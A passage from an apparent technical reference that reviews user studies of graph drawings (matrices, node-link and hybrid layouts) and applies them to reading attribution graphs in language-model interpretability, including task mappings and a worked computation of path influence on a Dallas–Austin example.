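|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded orthogonal | 0.190 (78) | 0.047 (36) | 0.154 (69) | 0.083 (48) |
| Hierarchical | 0.250 (69) | 0.142 (41) | 0.190 (55) | 0.214 (56) |
| Orthogonal | 0.547 (114) | 0.095 (17) | 0.369 (71) | 0.452 (66) |
| Matrix | 0.559 (187) | 0.047 (27) | 0.285 (145) | 0.809 (158) |

The matrix tied with the best drawing on out-degree, where the reader only has to count the filled cells in one row or column. On paths, its error rate was about three times that of the best drawing. The error rates are consistent with 84 answers per condition, one from each student on each graph, so 0.047 would mean four mistakes. None of the differences in out-degree errors is statistically significant, so the experiment shows only that the matrix is adequate for this task.

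The path question has a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would give an error rate of about 0.5. Students using the matrix did no better than that, despite taking more than twice as long as with the hierarchical drawing. On the cycle question they did much worse than random guessing, probably because most of the correct answers were "yes" and students who couldn't find a cycle answered "no".

The plain orthogonal drawing is also a node-link diagram, but it was almost as bad as the matrix on paths, which qualifies the usual advice to use node-link diagrams for path questions. Students did well on paths only with the two drawings that point links in a common direction where possible. The main pane of the attribution-graph viewer also does this, because it places nodes by layer from bottom to top.

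The common-neighbour result differs from that of Okoe and colleagues. Here readers took about twice as long with the matrix as with any of the node-link drawings, and they were not significantly more accurate with it than with any of them. Link direction may be the reason, because a directed matrix splits a node's links between its row and its column. If links in either direction count, the reader has to compare four strips of cells instead of two. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the graphs and participants also differed from those in the online experiments.

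### Fast answers and accurate answers

Di Giacomo, Didimo and colleagues compared an ordinary node-link diagram with three hybrids in *A User Study on Hybrid Graph Visualizations* (2021). The hybrids draw the dense parts of a network differently from the rest. NodeTrix draws each cluster as a small matrix and joins the matrices with lines. RCI-NodeTrix does the same but orders the rows and columns separately to reduce crossings. ChordLink draws each cluster as a circle with ribbons across it, and the same node can appear at several places on the circle.

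The study used three real networks, with 64 nodes and 177 links, 97 nodes and 212 links, and 118 nodes and 322 links. It kept the answers of 82 participants, mostly students and visualization researchers, who each saw static images in one style. Three of the six tasks were about links and paths. The table gives the mean error rate, with the time in seconds in brackets.

| Task | Node-link | ChordLink | NodeTrix | RCI-NodeTrix |
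|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a link between two nodes? | 0.191 (16.6) | 0.175 (26.1) | 0.350 (19.9) | 0.254 (23.5) |
| Which of two nodes has more links? | 0.143 (25.2) | 0.140 (36.4) | 0.238 (37.6) | 0.191 (40.0) |
| Is there a path of at most a given length? | 0.333 (24.6) | 0.140 (47.7) | 0.270 (42.7) | 0.143 (39.6) |

People using the ordinary diagram answered the path question fastest but made the most errors. They were wrong a third of the time, compared with about one time in seven for people using ChordLink or RCI-NodeTrix, and both differences are statistically significant. Di Giacomo and colleagues had predicted that clutter would cause such errors, for example when two links lie almost on the same line and a reader can't tell them apart. The results agree with this prediction, but the researchers didn't record which links people misread.

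Readers of a cluttered diagram may therefore see a path quickly but be wrong about it. Together with the shortest-path times of the matrix users who gave up, this result shows why neither speed nor accuracy alone is enough to judge a drawing.

The other three tasks were finding labels, judging which of two clusters was denser, and counting the links between two parts of the drawing. Error rates on these didn't differ significantly among the four styles. Di Giacomo and colleagues had expected the hybrids to do better on the last two.

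They also tried to collect answers through Mechanical Turk from people with a background in computer science, but discarded the data because the error rates were very high and the response times were too short for anyone to have thought about the questions. To guard against careless answers, Okoe and colleagues removed 29 responses that looked random and offered a bonus for the best result. Even so, their comparisons between drawings are probably more reliable than their absolute scores.

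If matrices are weak on path tasks because they show no route, drawing one should help. Henry and Fekete tried this in *MatLink* (2007), which draws links along the borders of a matrix and highlights connections as the pointer moves. It significantly outperformed conventional drawings on most tasks, especially those involving paths. MatLink combined the drawn links with highlighting, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

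*Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations* (Abdelaal, Angerbauer and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of drawing directed networks of up to 500 nodes in a study with 150 online participants. Besides node-link diagrams and matrices, it tested the bipartite layout, which lists every node on both of two parallel vertical axes and draws each link from its source on the left to its target on the right. In three tasks about the whole network, participants identified its type, counted its clusters and estimated its density. Two more tasks used networks of 50 and 20 nodes, and in one of them participants compared a node's incoming and outgoing links. Matrices were the most reliable across the tasks, while the bipartite layout was useful for showing overall structure. Participants never had to find a path, so the result doesn't conflict with the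 earlier experiments.

### Five ways of seeing a graph

These experiments show that a drawing is worse for a task, but not why. Bae and colleagues looked for the reasons in vision science. They condensed 27 perceptual phenomena that might matter for reading graphs into five mechanisms, each of which is involved in several tasks.

Attention limits detailed processing to part of what is in view, so that the rest doesn't interfere. It can be narrow, covering one node and its links or one row of a matrix, or broad enough to take in the whole drawing. Readers can also divide it, for instance between two clusters joined by a bridge, but they then process each one less efficiently. Adjacency tasks need narrow attention in one place, while path tasks require the reader to move it along the links. In vision experiments, people trace curves at about 40 degrees of visual angle per second, roughly the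 width of four fists held side by side at arm's length. Bae and colleagues expect this to apply to graphs, but crossings give the reader more chances to make mistakes.

Visual search means finding a target among other items. A single red node among grey ones stands out at once, however many grey ones there are. If nothing stands out, a reader who knows the target's colour or shape can skip items that don't match. Otherwise the reader checks items one by one. In a graph of 337 nodes that look alike, a reader who never checks a node twice will look at 169 on average to find the target. If the reader knows that the target is one of 30 blue nodes, the average falls to about 16. Most tasks begin with a search, and a path task needs two, one for each end.

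Perceptual organization joins separate marks into groups. People tend to group marks that are close together, look alike, lie on one smooth curve or have a line between them. This grouping lets a reader see clusters and connected components, and see a link and its two nodes as one unit. A layout can bring out some groups and hide others. In an example from Bae and colleagues, the layout of a student network could place students with the same major together or students who live near one another, and readers would notice different patterns in each.

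People use ensemble coding to estimate the properties of a set, such as its average size, colour or density, without inspecting each member. It suits overview tasks, such as judging which part of a matrix is fuller. It also affects adjacency tasks, where people can tell at a glance how many links a node has if there are fewer than four, but must count or estimate larger numbers. In a dense tangle, ensemble coding can mislead readers, who may see the lines as a texture and conclude that two nodes are connected when the lines only pass nearby.

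Object recognition matches what a reader sees to shapes in long-term memory. An experienced analyst can recognise a triangle of nodes or a separate component without working it out link by link. Bae and colleagues connect this mechanism mainly with finding clusters, components and bridges. Recognising a shape depends on what the reader has seen before, so practice should matter more than it does for seeing a node's brightness or position.

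### Results and explanations

Vision scientists have measured each of these mechanisms, mostly with displays much simpler than a graph, and graph researchers have measured people's errors and times on graph tasks. The claim that a particular mechanism makes a particular graph task easy or hard rests on the judgement of Bae and colleagues, who drew on earlier research and discussions among specialists. They illustrate it by explaining the results of four published experiments after the fact. One of these experiments, on finding groups of fully connected nodes, contradicts the guideline that fewer crossings make a drawing easier to read, and they call their explanation of it speculation.

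The framework fits the 2014 experiment well. Finding out-degree in a matrix takes one search and then reading a single row, while finding a path takes a new search for every link. But the framework came later, and other explanations fit too. Okoe and colleagues attribute some of the matrix's poor results to zooming and tiny labels. If they are right, better software could remove much of the difference, but better labels would help less if the cause is how many times a reader has to shift attention. The experiments on links and paths can't settle this because they recorded only answers and times.

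Memory may also explain some of the difficulty. The researchers' first grouping of the 27 phenomena included a class for internal representations, but the final five classes don't include it. Yet Abdelaal and colleagues point out that people reading a path from a matrix or a bipartite layout have to memorise labels unless the software helps. Accessibility tasks rely on memory too, so part of the difficulty of both path and accessibility tasks may have little to do with how well people see the drawing.

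Bae and colleagues propose experiments that could separate these causes. An eye tracker could show whether people who fail to find the node with the most links never looked at it or looked at it and misjudged it. Researchers could also count how many fewer places people look at when nodes have different colours. The general prediction, which an experiment could disprove, is that people will be faster and make fewer errors on tasks that need fewer shifts of attention.

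### From the tested graphs to attribution graphs

The table compares the size of the graphs in these experiments with the range that Bae and colleagues assume and with the size of the pruned graphs for the image model FLUX.1, given in the first section.

| Graphs | Nodes | Density | Directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghoniem and colleagues | 20 to 100 | 0.2 to 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 1 | No |
| Okoe and colleagues | 258 and 332 | 4.2 and 6.4 links per node | No |
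| *Compared drawing styles for directed graphs* | 77 to 122 | 2.5 to 3.5 links per node | Yes |
| Di Giacomo and colleagues | 64 to 118 | 2.2 to 2.8 links per node | No |
| Abdelaal and colleagues | 20 to 500 | Several levels | Yes |
| Framework of Bae and colleagues | 21 to 50 | 1.01 to 2.0 links per node | No |
| Pruned FLUX.1 attribution graphs | 337 on average | About 61 links per node | Yes |

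Studies in the field typically use small, undirected graphs. Abdelaal and colleagues cite a survey by Yoghourdjian and colleagues in which 80% of studies used networks of 100 nodes or fewer and 68% used undirected ones.

The FLUX.1 graphs have roughly as many nodes as the airport network but almost ten times as many links per node. Because an attribution graph is acyclic, each pair of nodes can have at most one edge. The 337 nodes form 56,616 pairs, so the 20,713 edges connect about 37% of them. Ghoniem and colleagues and Keller, Eckert and Clarkson tested denser graphs, but theirs had at most 100 and 50 nodes respectively. If the 2004 results carried over, a matrix would be the better drawing for most questions about the full graph, but not for following a path. No experiment covered here tested path finding at both the size and the density of the FLUX.1 graphs.

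Participants in these experiments decided whether a link existed, counted links or followed them, but they never had to judge a link's strength. In an attribution graph, the useful question is usually how much a node contributes. Pruning keeps nodes because they influence the output, so almost every node that remains can reach it. In the Dallas example, both "say a capital" and "say Austin" feed the logit, and what matters is that their shares are 0.1 and 0.7. Okoe and colleagues cite an experiment by Alper and colleagues in which people compared weighted brain networks more successfully with matrices than with node-link diagrams. This is some evidence on how people read weights, but comparing two networks isn't the same as tracing one output through a single network.

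The attribution-graph viewer lists a node's strongest inputs and outputs, so the reader doesn't have to trace lines to find neighbours. Error rates for static diagrams therefore probably overstate the difficulty of that step. The experiments of Ghoniem and colleagues and Okoe and colleagues are more comparable because participants could highlight a node and its links, though their software didn't rank the links by strength.

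The framework better fits the workspace, where readers pin the nodes they care about. The simplified Dallas graph has ten nodes and thirteen edges, or 1.3 edges per node. That density is within the range Bae and colleagues assume, though the graph is smaller than their minimum of 21 nodes and its edges still have directions and weights. Their account of attention and grouping is therefore more likely to apply to a finished circuit diagram than to the full graph. It doesn't cover how readers choose which nodes to pin, which they do while working with the full graph.

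Finally, the readers differ in experience and time. The airport participants rated their experience with network drawings at 2 out of 5 on average and had at most a minute for each question about links or paths. A researcher may spend an hour or two on one attribution graph and read dozens of them. Practice might reduce the matrix's disadvantage on paths, since most people have seen far more node-link diagrams than matrices. Okoe and colleagues couldn't check whether their participants improved over repeated questions, because the questions differed in difficulty and everyone saw them in the same order.

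## Turning a question about a circuit into a graph task

In those experiments, the researchers chose the questions. Someone reading an attribution graph has to choose their own, and often starts with a vague one, such as how the model knew the answer. The reader has to restate that question as a task on nodes and edges before the findings on graph reading can help.

Searches for this report found no published study of the questions that circuit readers ask. The closest work is *ConceptViz* (2025), a visual tool for exploring a model's features, whose designers listed the tasks it supports. These include finding features that match a concept, checking how a feature responds to new text, and testing by intervention whether the match is real. All of the tasks concern single features, not the connections between features.

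The remaining evidence comes from what circuit readers have published. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a system for describing attribution graphs automatically, states that the goal of circuit tracing is to identify which internal components contributed to a particular output. Hanna and colleagues also want to know what caused each feature to activate. Both involve finding the causes of an effect, so the reader has to follow the edges backwards. Patel and colleagues say that people who trace circuits often search backwards from the output.

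### The acronym example

Ameisen and colleagues present the most detailed published reading of a single graph in the paper that introduces their method. They gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with the single token "DAG". They describe the circuit but not how they read it, so the task labels below are inferences from the kinds of claims they make.

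The main claim is that three paths lead to the output, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". To find which words lead to the output, a reader traces back from the "DAG" logit, which is an accessibility task. Calling these three the main paths also requires judging how strong they are, since a pruned graph usually contains many more paths.

In each of the three paths, features for a word feed features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these feed a "say DAG" feature and the logit. Each step is an adjacency claim, because it states that one group of nodes has a direct edge to another. Ameisen and colleagues add that the edges into "say DAG" and the logit are positive, but a plain adjacency task doesn't cover an edge's sign. The paths meet at "say DAG". Finding that node is a common-connection task, in which the reader starts from the first-letter groups and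 looks for a node they all feed.

Each group also has a direct edge to the logit, so some of its effect skips the later steps. Checking for one of these edges is again an adjacency task. It is harder to tell how much of the effect takes the direct edge and how much takes the longer paths. Ameisen and colleagues report that the "Analytics" features act on the logit mostly through the groups "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and above. To check that claim, a reader has to compare the strength of one edge with the combined strength of several paths, and none of the four topology types in the 2006 taxonomy includes that comparison.

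To produce "DAG", the model also needs to be writing an acronym and to account for the N already there. Ameisen and colleagues found features for both, with positive edges to the logit. A reader would find these features by listing what feeds the logit, and would then have to work out what each one means. In Lee and colleagues' taxonomy, this kind of interpretation is a high-level task, and so is naming the boxes in the published diagram, such as "Digital", which stands for several features.

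Finally, Ameisen and colleagues say that the word "National" has minimal influence on the logit. This is a claim about total effect, because a word can have a path to the output and still contribute almost nothing. They suspect that "National" mainly affects the attention patterns. The graph contains no information about that effect, so the suspicion doesn't come from a graph task. They also tested the circuit by suppressing groups of features inside the model, which is separate from reading the graph.

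Most of these claims therefore combine a familiar graph task with a statement about strength or sign.

### What the tools help readers do

Software design is indirect evidence of what readers ask, because designers build for the questions they expect. Ameisen and colleagues wanted their viewer to let readers trace key paths through the graph and return to nodes and paths they had already explored. These aims match the two browsing tasks that Lee and colleagues describe, following a path and revisiting a node.

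The match is closer for revisiting than for tracing a key path. A browsing task gives the reader a path to follow, such as grass to rabbit to carnivore, whereas a circuit reader has to choose the path while following it. At each node, the reader looks at the ranked inputs and usually picks a strong one, continuing until they reach the prompt. Each step is the same procedure as finding the American crow's main food in the taxonomy's food-web example, so tracing a key path is a series of attribute-based tasks on links.

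*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) includes another viewer. Users can remove edges below a threshold, hide nodes that don't connect to the output, and click on an edge to see its weight. In the 2006 taxonomy, the first action filters links, the second has the software do an accessibility task, and the third retrieves a value. The designers evidently expected readers to care about how strong an edge is as well as whether it exists.

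The documentation also covers questions that the acronym example doesn't raise. Hanna and colleagues let users trace back from the difference between two candidate outputs, which helps explain why the model ranked one above the other. Lin describes the problem of labelling a feature that researchers can't understand from the words that activate it. An automatic method had labelled one such feature "citation numbers", but in every example the token after the most strongly activating one was "8", and a newer method labelled the feature "say 8". The evidence for that label came from text outside the graph.

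Some questions have no starting node. Patel and colleagues generated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model rate how interesting each one was, and reviewed the top ten by hand. They found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many active features related to rivers, although the prompt didn't mention water. When they let the model continue generating, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". Looking for anything surprising is an overview task that can lead to more specific questions, such as what drives the river features.

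### The questions and their nearest tasks

The table lists nine questions that circuit readers ask and the graph tasks that match them. The mapping is this reference's own analysis, based on the published circuits and the documentation, and has not been tested on readers.

| Reader's question | Start and end | Nearest task | What the reader must add | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drives this feature? | From the feature to the nodes that feed it | Adjacency | Direction (incoming edges only), weight, sign | Ranked list of nodes with signed weights |
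| Which tokens reach it? | From the feature back to the token nodes | Accessibility | Direction (backwards), combined strength of all paths | Each token with its total effect |
| What does a token affect later? | From the token node to features and logits | Accessibility | Direction (forwards), combined strength, sign | Later nodes with the effect on each |
| Where do two lines of computation join? | From two nodes to the earliest node that both reach | Common connection, including indirect links | Direction, amount from each side | One or a few nodes, with two amounts for each |
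| Which route matters most? | From a token or feature to a logit | Connectivity (shortest path) | Strength of the whole path instead of its length, sign | Ranked list of paths |
| Can the computation bypass a step? | From a node before the step to a node after it | Connectivity (articulation point) | Direction, strength of the routes that avoid the step | Share of the effect that avoids the step |
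| Which features form one step? | A set of features, with no end node | Connectivity (clusters) and naming groups | Meanings of the features, similarity of their edges | Named supernodes |
| What does a feature mean? | The feature alone | Attribute-based, then interpretation | Text that activates the feature, tokens it promotes | A label |
| How do two prompts differ? | Two whole graphs | Comparing graphs | Matching of nodes, features active on only one prompt | List of differences, with amounts |

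Finding which tokens reach a feature and finding what a token affects are the same task in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues use one description for both because the two directions give the same answer in an undirected graph.

An addition problem illustrates both the forward question and a join. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". The number 36 activates features for its exact value, its last digit and its approximate size, and these feed different paths. One path computes the last digit of the sum, while two others compute its size with different precision. The paths join at features for sums ending in 95. A reader can trace forward from "36" to see the paths divide, or trace from both numbers to find the features that depend on both.

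Choosing the wrong graph task can lead to a wrong picture of the circuit. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes the Dallas circuit roughly as a chain from Dallas to Texas to "capital" to Austin. Taken literally, this is a single path in which "capital" depends on Texas. In the graph that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Texas and "capital" are on separate paths that join at "say Austin".

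The chain and join readings predict different results. If the "capital" step depended on Texas, weakening the Texas features should weaken that step too, making the model less likely to name a capital. When Lin weakened the Texas features in Gemma-2-2B, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Weakening the "capital" features gave "Texas". Lin presents these results as support for the chain, but the "Albany" result fits a join better.

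### Comparing two prompts

Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program. The graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it computes x + y. To find out what a mechanism does in general, or which part of it responds to a change in the prompt, a reader has to compare graphs.

In the simplest case, the prompts differ by one word. Hanna and colleagues found Texas features in the Gemma-2-2B graph for the Dallas prompt and California features in the graph for its Oakland counterpart. Because the rest of the sentence is unchanged, the reader can be fairly confident that the two sets of features play the same role.

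Comparison can also reveal features that matter because they are inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and known answers suppress "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan includes only active features by default, so it doesn't show the suppressed ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at the features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. A reader making this kind of comparison needs all the nodes from both graphs, because the shared nodes may not include the crucial ones.

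It can be hard to decide whether two nodes in different graphs match. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature responded to only some of the contexts in which the model says the word. Someone comparing the graphs for two of these prompts node by node could conclude that the model uses different mechanisms when it may only use different features for the same step. Comparing supernodes can help, but the result then depends on whether the reader grouped the features consistently in both graphs.

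The *CircuitKIT* toolkit (2026) can show two or more circuits side by side, with heatmaps of how stable they are and how well their scores agree. The circuits can come from different tasks, or from different random seeds or algorithms for the same task, so researchers can check whether a circuit depends on the method that found it. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine the circuits for many inputs into one coherent account of a task.

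### How to classify a new question

The following procedure covers questions that aren't in the table:

1. Name the start and end as nodes. "How did the model know?" becomes "What does the 'Austin' logit depend on?" If there is no node to name, treat the question as an overview task and look for one.
2. Check that the graph contains what the question is about. It has no inactive features by default, and it has no information on why the model attended to one token rather than another.
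3. Choose the task. One edge from one node means adjacency, and any number of edges means accessibility. If the start and end are both fixed and the route matters, it is a path question. Two or more starting nodes with an unknown meeting point mean common connection, and a question about what remains when a step is gone means looking for an articulation point. Questions with no edges are about attributes or meaning, and questions with two graphs are comparisons.
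4. Add the direction, and decide whether the answer needs weights and signs. It usually does.
5. Decide on the form of the answer before looking at the graph, for example a ranked list or a percentage. This makes it clear when the search is finished.

Skipping the second step can give a correct answer that doesn't explain the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for the earlier "Sally" feed features that promote "Sally", so a reader who asks what drives the output gets a correct list of neighbours. That list doesn't explain how the model picked out "Sally". In simpler models, attention selects the word that followed the previous "Aunt", and the graph leaves out this step.

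Suppose someone asks why a model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" and not "football". The question concerns two logits, so the starting point is the difference between them, which circuit-tracer accepts as a target. The graph contains both logits and the active features that feed them. Finding only the immediate causes is an adjacency task on incoming edges, and the answer is a ranked list of those edges with their signs.

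The choice of starting point changes the ranking. Because edge weights are linear effects, a feature's edge to the difference between the two logits equals its edge to "basketball" minus its edge to "football". Suppose a general sports feature adds 3 to both logits, while a basketball feature adds 4 to "basketball" and subtracts 2 from "football". The two features score 3 and 4 when ranked by their effect on "basketball" alone, but 0 and 6 when ranked by their effect on the difference. The sports feature helps explain why the model named a sport, but not why it chose basketball.

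### Where the taxonomy fits badly

The 2006 taxonomy mostly treats a link as present or absent, but people reading circuits usually want to know how strong it is. The taxonomy's examples use link values only for single steps, so it is least suited to questions that involve several steps.

The simplified Dallas graph from the first section illustrates this. Ameisen and colleagues define the strength of a path as the product of the shares along it. There are three paths from "Dallas" to the "Austin" logit:

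| Path | Links | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas → logit | 2 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Dallas → Texas → say Austin → logit | 3 | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.196 |
| Dallas → say Austin → logit | 2 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |

The taxonomy defines the shortest path as the one with the smallest total. Here that is the path that skips Texas, which totals 0.8 and is the weakest of the three. The strongest path has the most links. Someone who took the shortest path for the model's main route would choose the weakest path instead of the strongest.

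The question "Can the computation bypass this step?" has a similar problem. Removing the Texas node leaves another route from "Dallas" to the logit, so Texas is not an articulation point. But about 83% of the total strength (0.336 of 0.406) goes through Texas. Both yes and no are therefore reasonable answers, and the percentage is more informative than either.

The distinction also matters in real models. Ameisen and colleagues compared several ways of predicting how much a model's output changes when they switch a feature off. A node's influence, which counts all its paths to the output, predicted the change significantly better than its direct edge alone. A reader who uses an adjacency task to answer a question about total effect will tend to misjudge which features matter.

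Whether a link appears in the graph depends partly on the pruning threshold. In the first section's example, lowering the threshold from the default of 0.8 to 0.7 removed about half of the nodes, along with any paths through them, though the model's computation was the same. A path missing from a pruned graph may still exist in the unpruned one, so a reader who needs a firmer answer has to check there.

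## Finding a feature's direct causes and the tokens that reach it

Finding what drives a feature is an adjacency task that involves a single row of the adjacency matrix. Finding which tokens reach the feature is an accessibility task, which requires combining all the rows between the feature and the prompt.

### Listing direct causes

The FLUX.1 graphs have about sixty edges per node even after pruning. To find a feature's strongest input in a drawing of such a graph, a reader has to trace every incoming line, judge its weight and remember the strongest so far. If the software lists the inputs sorted by weight, the reader can find the five strongest by reading the first five entries.

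The list doesn't show how the inputs depend on one another. In the Dallas example, Texas and "Dallas" are separate entries in the list for "say Austin", and the reader has to open the Texas list to see that Texas depends on "Dallas".

To find a feature's direct causes:

1. Select the feature at the right token position, since its causes can differ from one position to another.
2. Read the incoming list from the top, noting the sign of each weight.
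3. Convert the weights to shares of the total for all incoming edges.
4. Continue down the list until the shares cover most of the input, and note how much comes from error nodes.
5. Look at the passages that activate each of the top features to see what it responds to.

For "say Austin", the top two inputs, Texas and "say a capital", supply 80% of its total input. The "Dallas" token and an error node supply 10% each, so a tenth of the input is unexplained.

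The total in the third step should come from the unpruned graph. If pruning has removed some of the inputs, dividing by the total of those that remain makes their shares too large. For instance, if pruning left "Dallas" as the only input to Texas, its share would rise from 70% to 100%.

### Reading a node's neighbourhood in a drawing

Social network researchers often draw a node's neighbourhood as an ego network, which shows one chosen node (the ego), the nodes linked to it, the nodes linked to those, and so on. Ehlers, Pahr and colleagues (2024), in *Me! Me! Me! Me! A study and comparison of ego network representations*, compared four ways to draw one. Three were node-link diagrams. One had freely placed nodes and straight lines, one had nodes on rings around the ego, and one had nodes in layers by distance from the ego. The fourth was an adjacency matrix with its rows and columns grouped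 by distance.

They recruited 120 people online, 30 for each drawing, and 70 reported little or no experience with graphs. Everyone worked with the same network of 77 characters from *Les Misérables*, with Jean Valjean as the ego. Each of its 254 links was weighted by how often two characters appear together, and links with higher weights were more opaque. Participants could highlight a node's links by pointing at the node.

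The kind of drawing significantly affected accuracy on four of the six tasks. The table gives the median error rates for the matrix and for the node-link diagrams that were significantly better.

| Task | Matrix | Significantly better node-link diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Count a node's neighbours | 0.06 | All three (0) |
| Find the common neighbours of two nodes | 0.35 | Straight-line (0), radial (0.06) |
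| Count the links among the ego's neighbours | 0.70 | Straight-line (0.33), layered (0.20) |
| Count the nodes two steps from the ego | 0.10 | Layered (0) |

The three node-link diagrams did not differ significantly on any task. Ehlers and colleagues had expected the matrix to work best for counting, and they suggest that more training might have helped its users, who found it harder to learn. They recommend the layered diagram for people who aren't already familiar with another type of diagram.

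The task closest to finding a feature's main cause was to pick the ego's strongest link. Many participants, especially those using the matrix, chose a node that wasn't a neighbour of the ego. The paper is inconsistent about how much the type of diagram affected performance on this task. Its results section doesn't list the task among those with significant differences, but its discussion says that participants did worse with the matrix than with the layered diagram.

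Participants' comments support the case for lists. They left 124 positive remarks about highlighting and often asked for ways to filter links, look up nodes, count neighbours automatically and compare several nodes at once. The attribution-graph viewer already filters and ranks a node's neighbours. The study didn't include a sorted list, so it doesn't show how much more accurate a list would be. Its network was also undirected, with only 3.3 links per node.

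### Showing which way an edge runs

A reader looking for causes has to tell incoming edges from outgoing ones. Drawings usually mark direction with arrowheads, but these overlap where many edges meet. Holten, Isenberg and colleagues, in *An Extended Evaluation of the Readability of Tapered, Animated, and Textured Directed-Edge*, summarise two previous experiments. In the first, mentioned above, tapered lines with the wide end at the source did better than arrowheads, curved lines and colour gradients. Combining several of these cues brought no significant gain. In the second, moving dashes did as well as tapering.

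The third experiment compared tapered lines, moving dashes and a static pattern of "greater than" signs. The dashes and signs each had a second version that squeezed the pattern on short edges and stretched it on long ones, so that readers could judge an edge's length from a small part of it. Twenty-five people each did 300 trials, in which they saw a graph of 70, 140 or 280 nodes and said whether they could get from a green node to an orange one in exactly one step.

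Average times ranged from 1.32 to 1.57 seconds, and accuracy from 93.2% to 97.4%. About a quarter of the trials had a link in the right direction, so someone who always answered "no" would have scored about 75%. Tapered lines were the fastest, and the moving dashes with the adjusted pattern were the most accurate. The static signs were the slowest and least accurate. The only significant difference in time was between tapered lines and the unadjusted signs, but the adjusted dashes were significantly more accurate than tapered lines. Answers took 1.58 seconds on the densest graphs and 1.36 on the sparsest.

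These results matter less for the viewer's main pane, where all edges run upwards, than for hand-arranged diagrams, which may not keep the layers in order. Holten and colleagues warn that tapering may not work if line width or transparency also has to show something else, and circuit diagrams may need width for edge weight. Moving dashes leave the width free but don't work in print. The experiment tested only single steps in graphs where each node had one or two outgoing edges, so it doesn't show how well people follow longer paths or read denser graphs.

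### Tracing tokens by hand

A reader can find which tokens reach a feature by opening its strongest inputs, then the strongest inputs of those, and so on until every branch ends at a token or an error node. Following the three strongest inputs at each node gives nine paths after two steps and 81 after four.

The number of steps this takes depends on the transcoder. For a prompt with an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length from token to output of 2.3 with their cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Each feature in this chain strengthens the same signal, so the direct cause of one Copenhagen feature is often another Copenhagen feature. If a link in the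 chain is missing, the reader can't trace it further back.

The cross-layer transcoder reduces the chain to features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but can hide part of the mechanism. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If the original model also works this way, the shorter graph is less faithful to it.

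Tracing by hand also misses weak paths. If a hundred paths each carry 0.5% of the effect, together they carry half of it, but none would be near the top of a list.

Knowing whether a token can reach a feature is rarely informative. In the simplified Dallas graph, all three tokens and all three error nodes reach the "Austin" logit. Larger graphs have more routes. If edges joined 37% of pairs at random, matching the density of the pruned FLUX.1 graphs, two nodes with 30 others between them would have about a 99% chance of being connected by a two-edge path. Real edges aren't random, but the calculation shows why a path usually exists. A reader learns more by asking how much of the feature's input comes from each token.

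### Adding up all the paths

Influence adds up the strength of every path between two nodes. Ameisen and colleagues start from the matrix of shares, A, where each entry is the strength of the direct edge from one source to one target. This matrix differs from the raw edge weights A(s→t) in the first section.

Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the paths of two edges. To get the entry in A² for "Dallas" and the logit, one goes through every possible middle node, multiplies the share from "Dallas" to that node by the share from that node to the logit, and adds the products. A³ does the same for paths of three edges. The total influence is therefore

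B = A + A² + A³ + …

An attribution graph has no cycles, so no path is longer than the number of layers allows, and the series ends. A short formula gives the same result:

```
AB       = A² + A³ + A⁴ + …  =  B − A
(I − A)B = A
B        = (I − A)⁻¹A  =  (I − A)⁻¹ − I
```

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The last step works because A = I − (I − A). A computer can find B with one matrix inversion, without listing the paths.

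The table shows the row of each matrix for the "Austin" logit in the Dallas example. The error column adds up the three error nodes.

| Matrix | "Dallas" | "capital" | "state" | Error | Texas | Say a capital | Say Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A² | 0.210 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| A³ | 0.196 | 0.168 | 0.112 | 0.084 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
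| B | 0.406 | 0.228 | 0.172 | 0.194 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.7 |

The influence of "Dallas" is 0.14 + 0.196 + 0.07 = 0.406, the sum of the three paths from the previous section. "Dallas" has no direct edge to the logit, so a reader who looked only at the logit's direct inputs would miss the most influential token.

The first four totals add up to 1. Each row of A adds up to 1, so each step back from the logit passes on the full amount until it reaches tokens and error nodes, which have no inputs. The totals for the three feature nodes overlap with the first four because the same paths run through the feature nodes.

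For a small graph, it is quicker to work backwards by hand:

1. Give the logit a score of 1.
2. Take the latest node that hasn't yet passed on its score, and divide its score among its inputs according to their shares.
3. Repeat until only tokens and error nodes are left.

The logit gives 0.7 to "say Austin", 0.2 to Texas and 0.1 to "say a capital". "Say Austin" then gives 0.28 to Texas, which brings Texas to 0.48, and 0.07 to "Dallas". Texas gives 70% of its score, or 0.336, to "Dallas", so the total for "Dallas" is again 0.406. Working from the latest layer to the earliest ensures that each node has its full score before it passes anything on.

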